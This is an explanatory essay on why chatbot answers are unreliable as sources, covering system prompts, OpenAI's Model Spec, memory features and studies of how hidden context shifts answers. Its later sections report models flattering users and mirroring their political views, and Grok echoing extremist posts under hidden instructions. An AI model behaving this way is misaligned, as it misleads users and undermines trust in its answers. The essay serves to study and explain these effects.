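# How far language model answers can be relied on as sources, and how hidden context shapes them

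## What goes into a chatbot's answer, and what makes something a source

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text. The model produces an answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. People use chatbots much as they use an encyclopaedia or a well-read colleague, to find out whether something is true. How far they can rely on the answer depends partly on the model and partly on things that most of them never see. Before the model produces its first word, the company's software assembles a text called the context, and the user's question may be a small part of it. Hidden context is any text in that context, or any setting of the system, that the reader of an answer cannot see.

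In March 2026, two colleagues were working on a project that used the OpenAI API, the interface through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models. They wanted more accurate responses, and one suggested changing the request so that the model would do more reasoning. The other asked ChatGPT whether this was possible and got an unqualified no. The first then asked it essentially the same question from a separate account, and it answered yes, provided the request went through OpenAI's "Responses API".

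Neither answer is entirely correct. About fifteen months earlier, OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) had introduced a parameter named `reasoning_effort`, which lets developers control how long the model thinks before answering. OpenAI's current developer documentation gives the setting's name in both of the company's interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. So the "no" was wrong, and the "yes" included a restriction that does not exist, although OpenAI does recommend Responses for reasoning models and offers a few extra options only there. The "no" could be correct if it referred to an older model without the setting, but the answer included no such qualification.

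The software developer Simon Willison (2025) has complained that chatbots are bad at answering questions about themselves, which he finds unsurprising because a model's training text is older than the latest version of the product around it. That would explain why both answers were unreliable, but not why they were opposite. The difference could have come from the wording of the two questions, the personal instructions each user had saved, their earlier conversations, or chance. All of these varied at once, so we can't tell from two answers which was responsible.

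### What the software assembles

The earliest input to a chatbot's answer is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that store what the model learned from its training text. Every user of a given model version gets the same weights, so if both colleagues' questions went to the same version, the weights cannot explain the disagreement.

The system prompt comes next. It is a set of instructions that the model's developer, or the company running the product, places before the conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes it as taking precedence over what the user types, and reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct the model not to disclose them.

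A chatbot's answer can also depend on memory, meaning facts about the user that the chatbot stores and adds to later conversations. According to Willison, the newer form of this feature in ChatGPT automatically includes relevant details from summaries of earlier conversations. If a user who mentioned a project weeks ago types the same words as a stranger, the chatbot may therefore receive a slightly different question.

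The earlier part of the current conversation goes in as well, and it can include text that the user does not see. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which according to OpenAI takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's API does not return that text to the developer, but by default the GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns as part of the context for the next one. The history can also be shortened, so in a long session the model may receive a good deal less text than the user remembers writing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming assistant in which one component selects material for the context and another compacts it to fit a token budget before the model starts work.

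Next, the software may add web pages or documents that it retrieves because they seem relevant to the question. The question comes last in the context. The model then draws each word of its answer from a probability distribution, so chance affects every word.

Chatbots often need hidden context to answer a short question. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) gives the example of a user who types "Search related documentation for me" into Gemini CLI, a Google tool that runs in a programmer's terminal. Those five words are the explicit part of the interaction. The implicit part can include the state of the terminal, text retrieved earlier, the use of stored memory and the status of any tools. Without it, "related" would have nothing to refer to.

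*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) claims that the quality of every response depends mainly on what the model is allowed to see. That emphasis is natural for engineers who take the model as given and can change only what surrounds it, but a weak model with an excellent context is still a weak model. Even so, a few words can have a very large effect. A survey of the field by Lingrui Mei, Jiayu Yao and others cites an experiment in which adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The models tested are now old, and many newer ones reason before answering without any such prompt, so the figure should not be assumed to apply to them.

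### The answer as a draw

The same survey gives the standard mathematical form. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the probability of an answer Y, given a context C, as a product over its tokens:

P(Y | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | y₁, C) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, C) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of the first token given the context, the second is the probability of the second token given the context and the first token, and so on. Each chosen token therefore affects the probabilities of the tokens after it. If the first word is "No", the model continues with text that fits that answer, usually an explanation of why the thing is impossible, even if the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" were fairly close.

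Mei and colleagues then break C into components: instructions, external knowledge, definitions of tools, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. For a reader trying to judge an answer, a slightly different division is handier, with the weights and the settings brought in alongside the text:

P(answer | weights, system prompt, memory, history, retrieved text, question, settings)

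"Settings" include the reasoning effort and how randomly the model chooses words. Tool definitions can be counted as part of the system prompt, and facts such as today's date as part of whichever piece of context contains them. Mei and colleagues describe the model as maximizing the probability of its output, but a chatbot commonly samples from the distribution instead, so it sometimes gives a less probable answer.

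The table below shows what people usually see of each term. The last column covers readers who get the answer second-hand, in an email or a screenshot.

| Term | The person who asked | Someone who sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The product's name, sometimes the model version | Nothing |
| System prompt | Usually nothing; some companies publish theirs, at least in part | Nothing |
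| Memory | Perhaps a list of saved facts, seldom which of them went into this answer | Nothing |
| History | The visible messages, without the full hidden reasoning | Nothing |
| Retrieved text | Often links, seldom the exact passages that the model received | Links, if they are in the answer |
| Question | All of it | Nothing, unless the asker passes it on |
| Settings | A menu choice, such as a "thinking" mode | Nothing |

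The expression allows two explanations for the colleagues' contradictory answers. Their conditions may have differed, for instance in memory or wording, so that each drew from a different distribution, one leaning towards "no" and the other towards "yes". Or their conditions may have been effectively the same, and they got different draws from a single distribution. Repeating the question from one account would help reveal the second possibility, because the answers would vary. It would do little to reveal the first, because every repetition would carry the same memory and instructions.

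### Two senses in which an answer is a source

Historians and librarians separate primary sources from secondary ones. A primary source is first-hand evidence, such as a letter, a court transcript or the minutes of a meeting. eCampusOntario's *Primary versus secondary sources* describes it as "a surviving trace of the past available to us in the present." Montreat College's *Primary Sources vs. Secondary Sources*, which takes its definitions from the Library of Congress, describes a secondary source as an account or interpretation by someone without first-hand experience of the events.

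Whether a document is a primary source depends on the research it is used for, not on the kind of document it is. Morehead State University describes primary documents as those closest to the subject of the inquiry, and Mary Baldwin University notes that the same document can be primary or not, depending on its function in the research. An old magazine article on the health benefits of smoking is first-hand evidence of what magazines told their readers, but it is close to worthless as evidence of what smoking does to the lungs.

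In the same way, a chatbot's answer is first-hand evidence of what one system produced under one set of conditions, but only an indirect report about the world. Suppose a historian of technology wants to know what ChatGPT told people about OpenAI's API in March 2026. A saved copy of the "no" is the closest source there is, and the error makes it more interesting. For a programmer who wants to know whether the setting exists, the same "no" is hearsay. OpenAI's documentation is closer to the subject, and the API itself is closer still and takes a minute to test.

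A chatbot's answer is also a peculiar kind of hearsay, and "secondary source" may be too generous a name for it. A historian who didn't witness the events has normally read the letters and minutes, and cites them so that readers can check. An answer that comes from the weights alone doesn't summarize any particular document. Training has blended manuals, forum posts and guesses into one set of numbers, so readers can't trace a sentence back to its source. Retrieved text helps because an answer with a link leads readers to a page they can rely on instead of the answer.

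A saved answer is first-hand evidence only that ChatGPT produced this text on this occasion. "ChatGPT holds that the setting does not exist" is a claim about the whole distribution of its answers, and supporting it would take many draws under varied conditions. Those conditions are hard to record because companies change them without notice. Neumann and colleagues show xAI adding and deleting instructions in the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within a single week of July 2025, so a product name without a date does little to identify the conditions. Researchers who send requests through an API and write their own system prompt have more control, but perhaps not full control, since GPT-5 appeared to Willison to have a hidden system prompt there too, separate from the developer's.

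### What a "yes" is worth

An indirect report can still be good evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often it appears when the claim is true than when it is false. A worked example with invented numbers shows the role of hidden context.

If a model answers "yes" to 90% of true claims of a certain kind and to 20% of false ones, a "yes" is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, which is used to revise a probability given new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds on the claim by 4.5. Someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

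Now add a 30% chance that a hidden instruction forces the model to answer "yes" whatever the truth. The "yes" can come about in two ways, from the instruction or, in the remaining 70% of cases, from the model's ordinary behaviour:

P(yes | true) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93

P(yes | false) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

The factor drops to 0.93/0.44, about 2.1, so the same reader seeing the same "yes" should now be only 68% confident in the claim. The model's knowledge is unchanged, but its answer now separates true claims from false ones less reliably.

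The possible instruction weakens only a "yes" as evidence. A "no" can occur only when the instruction is absent, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the claim is true and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it is false. That ratio is one to eight, the same as it would be if there were never an instruction, and it lowers the reader's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 11%. If a shop's chatbot may have been instructed to recommend the shop's products, its praise is weaker evidence, but its advice against buying one of them keeps its full weight.

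Asking again helps less than one might expect. Without the instruction, two independent yeses would multiply the odds by 4.5 twice, a factor of about 20. With a 30% chance that one instruction lies behind both, the factor for two yeses is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.81)/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04), or about 2.6, and it never exceeds 2.7 however many yeses come in a row. After the third, each further "yes" mainly makes it more likely that the instruction exists. These figures still overstate the value of repetition because they treat the model's own mistakes as independent, and a model that has a fact wrong in its weights will tend to get it wrong each time.

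Hidden text can also supply the correct answer, although everything so far assumes that it is unrelated to the truth. Willison approves of an instruction in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that directs the model to fetch the tool's current documentation when a user asks how the tool works. Had ChatGPT followed a similar instruction in March 2026, the two colleagues might well have got the same, correct answer. In the invented example, suppose the 30% is instead the chance that hidden context supplies the right answer and the model repeats it. A "yes" then has probability 0.93 if the claim is true and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if it is false, a factor of about 6.6, so the reader who began at 50% ends at 87%. But the reader can't tell from the screen whether a "yes" was given under a gag order or came from the documentation.

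## Instructions the user does not see

A gag order would normally reach the model through its system prompt. Instructions often come in more than one layer. The developer that trained the model writes the first, and a company that builds a product on it (the deployer) adds its own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a cooking app. The developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, the deployer tells it to provide healthy recipes, and the user asks what to cook. The model will suggest something healthy, and a user who doesn't know about the deployer's instruction may take that as the model's general view of what to cook.

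### Which instruction prevails

OpenAI has a public rulebook, the Model Spec, for cases where the layers disagree. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, every rule and every instruction has an authority level, and where two conflict the model should follow the higher one. From the top, the levels are:

1. **Root**: rules that neither deployers nor users can override.
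2. **System**: further instructions from OpenAI, which deployers and users also cannot override.
3. **Developer**: instructions from the company building on the model.
4. **User**: what the person in the conversation asks for.
5. **Guideline**: defaults that give way to instructions from developers or users.

The names invite confusion. Most people would call a deployer's text a system prompt, but in OpenAI's scheme it has only developer authority.

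In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help making a bomb, and the safety rule takes priority over the request. In another, a user asks the model to "roast" them. That request generally overrides OpenAI's policy against abuse, because the policy has a lower authority level than the user. An instruction's authority therefore doesn't depend only on who wrote it.

The Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which would have applied to the two colleagues' question in March. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, lists another revision from 29 October that reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and added guidance on memory and personalization. The announcement mentions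 no change to the order of authority.

The Spec describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, but models do not always comply. Neumann and colleagues (2026) cite research in which models did not consistently follow system prompts, particularly in long conversations and when instructions were complicated. Training also limits how much a prompt can change a model's behavior.

An order of authority also matters only when instructions conflict, and most hidden instructions don't conflict with anything the user said. The person who asked what to cook expressed no view on healthy food, so the deployer's preference determined the answer. Users can't tell from a recipe that some rule is at work, as they could from a refusal.

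### Who can see the whole

Users see their own messages. Deployers see the instructions they wrote, but usually not the developer's. When several companies stand between the developer and the user, each may not know what the others added. Developers know their own instructions, but not necessarily every product that uses their model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that, depending on the arrangement, no single party may be well placed to understand all the instructions.

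The computer that runs the model receives the whole assembled text, so its operator could in principle record everything. But the operator couldn't learn from a log of one request why a deployer chose some phrase, or which of two layers of instructions caused a bad answer. If a bank's chatbot starts treating some customers worse than others, the bank can't tell from its own instructions whether the fault lies in them, in the developer's text, or in how the two combine.

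### One fact, two places

In 2025, Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters which layer of the prompt contains a fact about the user. They used six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 50 demographic descriptors, such as "socialist", "Black" and "union leader". The descriptors mostly follow the categories that European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

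In one condition, the system prompt described the user as, for example, a socialist. In another, the system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, and the user's message included "I am a socialist". Two more conditions hinted at the user's identity through tastes and habits, and a control condition left it out. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero throughout.

Their first outcome measure concerned how the models describe people. For each of the 50 listeners, a model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, which makes 2,500 descriptions per condition. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each listener the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest, then averaged over listeners:

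Bias = average over listeners of (highest negative score − lowest negative score)

ΔBias = Bias with the fact in the system prompt − Bias with the fact in the user's message

A high bias means that the model describes some groups far more negatively than others to the same listener. A positive ΔBias means that this spread is wider when the system prompt identifies the listener. With the identity stated outright, the differences were:

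| Developer | Smaller model | ΔBias | Larger model | ΔBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

These scores normally run from 0 to 1, so the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is large. The gap for GPT-4o mini is negligible. The larger model has the bigger gap in every pair, though three pairs are limited evidence for a general rule. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the gaps for the two Claude models fell by about half, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B showed slightly more bias with the hints in the user's message.

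In the excerpts, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but prop up inequality and the exploitation of workers. For a nationalist, it described them as lacking the courage to stand up for the nation. When the user's message gave the same identities instead, the model gave both users much the same neutral paragraph about people who borrow ideas from left and right. The first pair of answers looks like sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear.

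The placement of the fact may explain only part of the difference, however. The explicit system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message contained no such instruction. Some models apparently read it as a request to play the part, and began answers with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". Using identical words in both places would have separated the effect of placement from that of the instruction. Even so, a sentence or two of hidden text about the listener can coincide with very different descriptions of the same people.

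The second outcome measure was how the model ranked cases by priority when making decisions. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants, loans and evacuations, each with four cases to rank. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said that the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message said so. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The model's prose also changed into an unrequested imitation of Black American speech.

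When the user's identity was stated outright, stating it in the system prompt moved rankings further from the control condition than stating it in the user's message in all of the six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the paper describes the two deviations as similar in size. When the identity was only hinted at, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints were in the user's message. The evidence that the system prompt has a stronger effect is therefore weaker for decisions than for descriptions. The study also didn't test an irrelevant change of wording, such as a remark that the user likes tea, so some of the movement may be what any change of wording would produce.

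In their discussion, Neumann and colleagues write that system prompts alter decisions "about these groups". The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the demographic identity was that of the person asking for the ranking, and the four cases being ranked had no demographic labels. It shows that a model's ranking can depend on who is asking, which is still troubling if the asker is a hospital administrator.

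These numbers should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026. All six models are at least two years old, and newer ones commonly reason before they answer. The researchers also used APIs with their own short prompts, whereas a consumer product adds pages of instructions that they could not have inspected or removed. The experiment shows that hidden text about a user could change answers in several widely used models, but measuring the size of the effect in a current product would require a new experiment.

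### Grok's instructions

The best-documented case of hidden instructions in a product people used is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users of Grok 3 found signs of an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation, both in the reasoning Grok displayed and in the text it gave as its own prompt. A chatbot's account of its instructions is poor evidence by itself, but Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that the line had existed. He said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had since removed it. The instruction's existence is therefore well established, but the explanation for it rests on xAI's word.

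While that instruction was in force, an answer saying that Musk did not spread misinformation was weak evidence, for the same reason that the shop chatbot's praise was. Links would not have protected the reader, because the instruction was about which sources to use. Every cited page could have been genuine and accurately summarized, even if critical pages were left out.

By July 2025 xAI was publishing Grok's prompts in a public repository that records each change, so outsiders no longer had to rely on recitals. The edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce run as follows:

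- **9 July**: xAI deleted a sentence telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.
- **12 July**: it added a milder version, saying that responses "can be" politically incorrect if well substantiated.
- **15 July**: it deleted a passage on dry humour and vulgarity, and added that responses must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI."

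The first deletion came just after Grok had posted racist and hateful replies on X. The timing suggests that xAI thought the sentence had contributed, but a date in a repository cannot show that the sentence caused the replies. Testing this would require running the same model on the same posts with and without the sentence, and outsiders could not recreate the whole system.

Neumann and colleagues report that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the prompt for the July replies, but that explanation seems to belong to an earlier episode, in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. In its apology of 12 July, posted through Grok's own account, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, which it said had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok too ready to echo extremist posts by users. If that is right, part of the cause lay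 in software that decides which instructions and posts reach the model. Readers of the repository could not have checked xAI's explanation, because they could not see that software there.

### Publishing the prompt

xAI is unusual in publishing its prompts at all. When Neumann and colleagues gathered 1,309 system prompts in July 2025, they found official ones for general chatbots from two major developers. Anthropic's release notes supplied nine, averaging 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and xAI's repository supplied four, averaging 3,212. For ChatGPT the researchers turned to collections of leaked prompts. Even Anthropic's disclosure was partial, since Willison noted in 2025 that its published text left out the instructions for tools such as web search.

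*OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, names the Model Spec as the main document that OpenAI publishes on system instructions. The Spec explains OpenAI's general intentions and which instructions take priority. A system prompt alone would not explain these, but the Spec does not include the exact words that ChatGPT received before a particular answer.

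Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their prompts secret, since attackers could use a published prompt to learn which safeguards to work around, and competitors could use it to learn how the product achieves its effects. The security argument is somewhat weaker when leaked prompts are easy to find, and one public collection on GitHub had about 65,900 stars, the site's mark of approval, by July 2025. A determined attacker will look there, but an ordinary user who wants to know why an answer leans one way probably won't, and couldn't easily tell whether the leaked text was genuine.

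One argument for publishing system prompts is that they are written in ordinary language, so anyone can read an instruction to avoid a topic and object to it, whereas most people couldn't interpret a model's weights. Users who can't see the prompt may also mistake opinions the company wrote there for the model's own. Companies can change a prompt in minutes, and a published history lets readers see what changed. Neumann and colleagues found that, within months, Anthropic's prompts went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content altogether.

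Their 2026 paper also surveyed 109 English-speaking users about what they wanted. Of these, 68% definitely wanted transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, for instance when a chatbot gives medical or legal advice. However, 73% also accepted security risks as a valid argument against publication, and 57% accepted the risk of misuse. The most popular format was the complete prompt (27%), followed by a summary (23%). Most users (79%) wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

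These are answers to a questionnaire, and 44% of the respondents used AI at least daily. Asking for transparency in a survey takes no effort, and many of the 89% might never open a 2,000-word prompt. Publication is still useful because the few who do read the prompts can warn everyone else, as the few who read company accounts can.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells US federal agencies how to buy language models under an executive order that requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also request system prompts, as part of "enhanced" transparency, if they decide that their planned use calls for it.

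That second tier addresses the problem of layers, since an agency can ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose any system prompts or filters of its own. But the memo does not require anyone to publish what the agency receives. It also exempts national security systems. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

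Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) on the subject cites the memo. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

### What a published prompt leaves out

If a company publishes its complete system prompt with dates, a reader can find the version in force when the chatbot gave its answer. The reader still won't know what a deployer added below that prompt, or which stored facts and web pages were also in the context.

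The prompt's wording may also reveal less about the model's answers than it seems to. An instruction to be "neutral" or "fair" leaves the model to apply a contested term, and the result depends on training that the prompt does not describe. The prompt does not identify the model either. On the day it revised the Spec in October, OpenAI also made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people who were on the Free and Go plans or not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model that ChatGPT can switch to after they reach their GPT-6 message limits.

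If the two colleagues of March 2026 were using the same version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's instructions were probably the same for both. Identical instructions, like identical weights, could not have caused their disagreement, so even a perfect copy of the instructions might have explained little.

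## Memory, conversation history and the wording of the question

The two colleagues' requests also differed in their account history and in how each colleague worded the question.

### How a fact gets into memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, in a form it now calls saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used records from real accounts to trace how it worked. ChatGPT can use tools, such as an image generator, and one named "bio" keeps a list of facts about the user. When a message contains something that might be useful later, the model sends this tool a short sentence to store, such as "User likes Nirvana".

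In later conversations, the software puts the stored sentences into the context before the user's first message. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design in current chatbots, based partly on system prompts that outsiders have extracted. The model receives "User is vegetarian" as text, much as if the user had typed it at the top of every conversation, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

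ChatGPT no longer relies on that list alone. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which composes memories from many past chats. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the newest version also updates these memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one once July is over. Users can read and correct a summary of the memories. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature, memory sources, which shows users the information ChatGPT used to personalize an answer.

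Most research on memory either predates the 2026 version or simulates memory by pasting a profile into the prompt, so the numbers may not hold for ChatGPT today.

### What ends up in it

Dash and colleagues studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain a copy. The records of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the messages that had triggered these entries for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "store". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a detectable one.

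A keyword search can miss a request such as "keep this in mind", but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger and quite different group of 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In data running to February 2026, they searched in several languages, allowed for typing errors, and classed 95.4% of 7,051 entries as automatic. OpenAI now says that saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. The two counts suggest that the cue was seldom an instruction, although OpenAI did disclose in its help pages that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

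Users can also find it hard to get something saved to memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a set of political opinions. They repeated the same statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored nothing. When they discussed abortion instead, giving reasons and answering its questions, it saved an entry after eight messages. It then saved "I support DEI programs" on the first attempt in a new chat. On another account, 11 messages in favour of gun rights produced no entry.

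The entries are mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each one followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some in the last two groups may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to. The Nirvana entry was one of the weakly supported ones. The user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", which someone might also write when choosing a present for another person.

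A true memory entry can also mislead later if it loses its date or circumstances. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had stored some passing symptoms as lasting conditions. A cough may then reappear in the context of a question about exercise long after the user has recovered.

In Dash and colleagues' data, 52% of the entries contained something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or goal. Such entries help a chatbot tailor its advice, but they also reveal what the user would like to hear.

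### The same questions from 800 accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in the same prompts and copied out the answers. For comparison, the researchers sent the prompts repeatedly through APIs to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no memory or history.

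Nine of the 13 prompts each asked for five recommendations. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of the answers users received. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Two other prompts were multiple-choice questions from the "college medicine" part of MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. For one of them, the answers users received included all four options.

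The medical result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers picked questions that already got varying answers through the API. This was a sensible way to avoid questions with obvious answers, but it means we can't use the result to estimate how often medical answers in general depend on the account.

Memory may also explain only part of the gap. A consumer app adds its own long system prompt, may search the web, and can use settings that an API request doesn't. Any of these could have kept Tesla off the list. With only one answer per person, the 35% figure also can't show how much users differ. Tesla might have had a 35% chance of appearing for everyone, or it might have always appeared for about a third of users and never for the rest.

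Wang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they used only the API and added only a simulated user, as either old conversations or a short profile. They then asked each model 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more across ten simulated users than across ten plain runs, even though the added context had nothing to do with the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any plain run. The variation in accuracy was small, but comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

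The researchers also counted how often personal context produced an answer that the model had not given without it. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with a simulated history that was absent from its ten answers without one. This figure overstates the effect of the history, because ten more answers without a history would also have included some new ones by chance.

### Agreement and mirrored opinions

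Neumann and colleagues' experiment with political identities showed what looked like sycophancy when the system prompt described the listener in a few words. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested for it with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave each student's conversations to five models and measured how the answers changed.

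To measure what they call agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all ten. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have told them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

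| Model | No context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profile is a summary that a model distilled from the same conversations, yet it had more effect than the full text. This is probably because the researchers supplied the profile along with an instruction to personalize the answer, as Jain and colleagues themselves suggest. The 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore measure the combined effect of the profile and the instruction. A commercial chatbot may give its model a similar instruction.

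Some models apparently become more agreeable when the context is longer, even if it contains nothing about the user. Unrelated artificial conversations about facts and writing tasks still raised sycophantic answers by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy in GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly with either kind of personal context.

The researchers separately tested for perspective sycophancy, their term for models mirroring a user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as abortion, trade and taxes, once with a student's conversations in the context and once without. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation came to their own views. The conversations alone made no significant difference. But when the model could describe the student's politics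 very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing about them.

That is a modest shift, and harder to notice than flattery, because every sentence in such an explanation may be true and the slant shows only in the choice of policy. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu saw something similar in ChatGPT itself, running GPT-4o. They gave it Republican views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes from one account, and Democratic views from another. Its answers to other questions then referred more to "economy" and "local" for the Republican account, and more to "democracy" and "global" for the Democratic one. The study was small and qualitative, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

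The *Columbia Journalism Review* overview *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) cites a paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally reward sycophancy. The overview also notes that nobody had yet directly tested how personalization affects the news and news sources that chatbots present.

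### Memories in the wrong place

Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench to test whether models can ignore memories that they should ignore. It has 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 stored facts about an imaginary user. In 200 cases, facts from one part of the user's life could leak into an answer about another part. In another 200, the user's stored beliefs could sway an answer that should be neutral. The remaining 100 are a control, in which a good answer needs the memory.

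The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% and 59% respectively. Three models failed every sycophancy case.

These rates don't mean that chatbots with memory nearly always flatter their users. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, kept the most effective ones, and checked them on further models. They also ran each leakage and sycophancy case three times and counted one bad answer as a failure. If a single answer is bad with probability p, then

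P(at least one bad answer in three) = 1 − (1 − p)³

With p = 0.22, this gives 53%. A 53% failure rate means that between 22% and 53% of answers were bad, depending on how evenly the failures are spread over the cases. The 97% rate for sycophancy means that at least 69% were bad, which is still very high for questions that didn't invite agreement.

The failures come largely from the memories. When the researchers replaced each user's facts with those from another case, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. In one common kind of leakage, the model applied the user's traits to another person the question was about. For example, a user who asks what to cook for a visiting friend may get a menu that suits the user's diet.

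Removing memories prevents such mistakes, but it also makes the model fail more often on questions that need a memory. The researchers tried passing on only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. With a strict threshold, average leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, while failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, those failures rose only from 19% to 27%. Leakage fell to 31%, but sycophancy barely changed. A filter for relevance will let through a stored belief about investing when the question is about investing.

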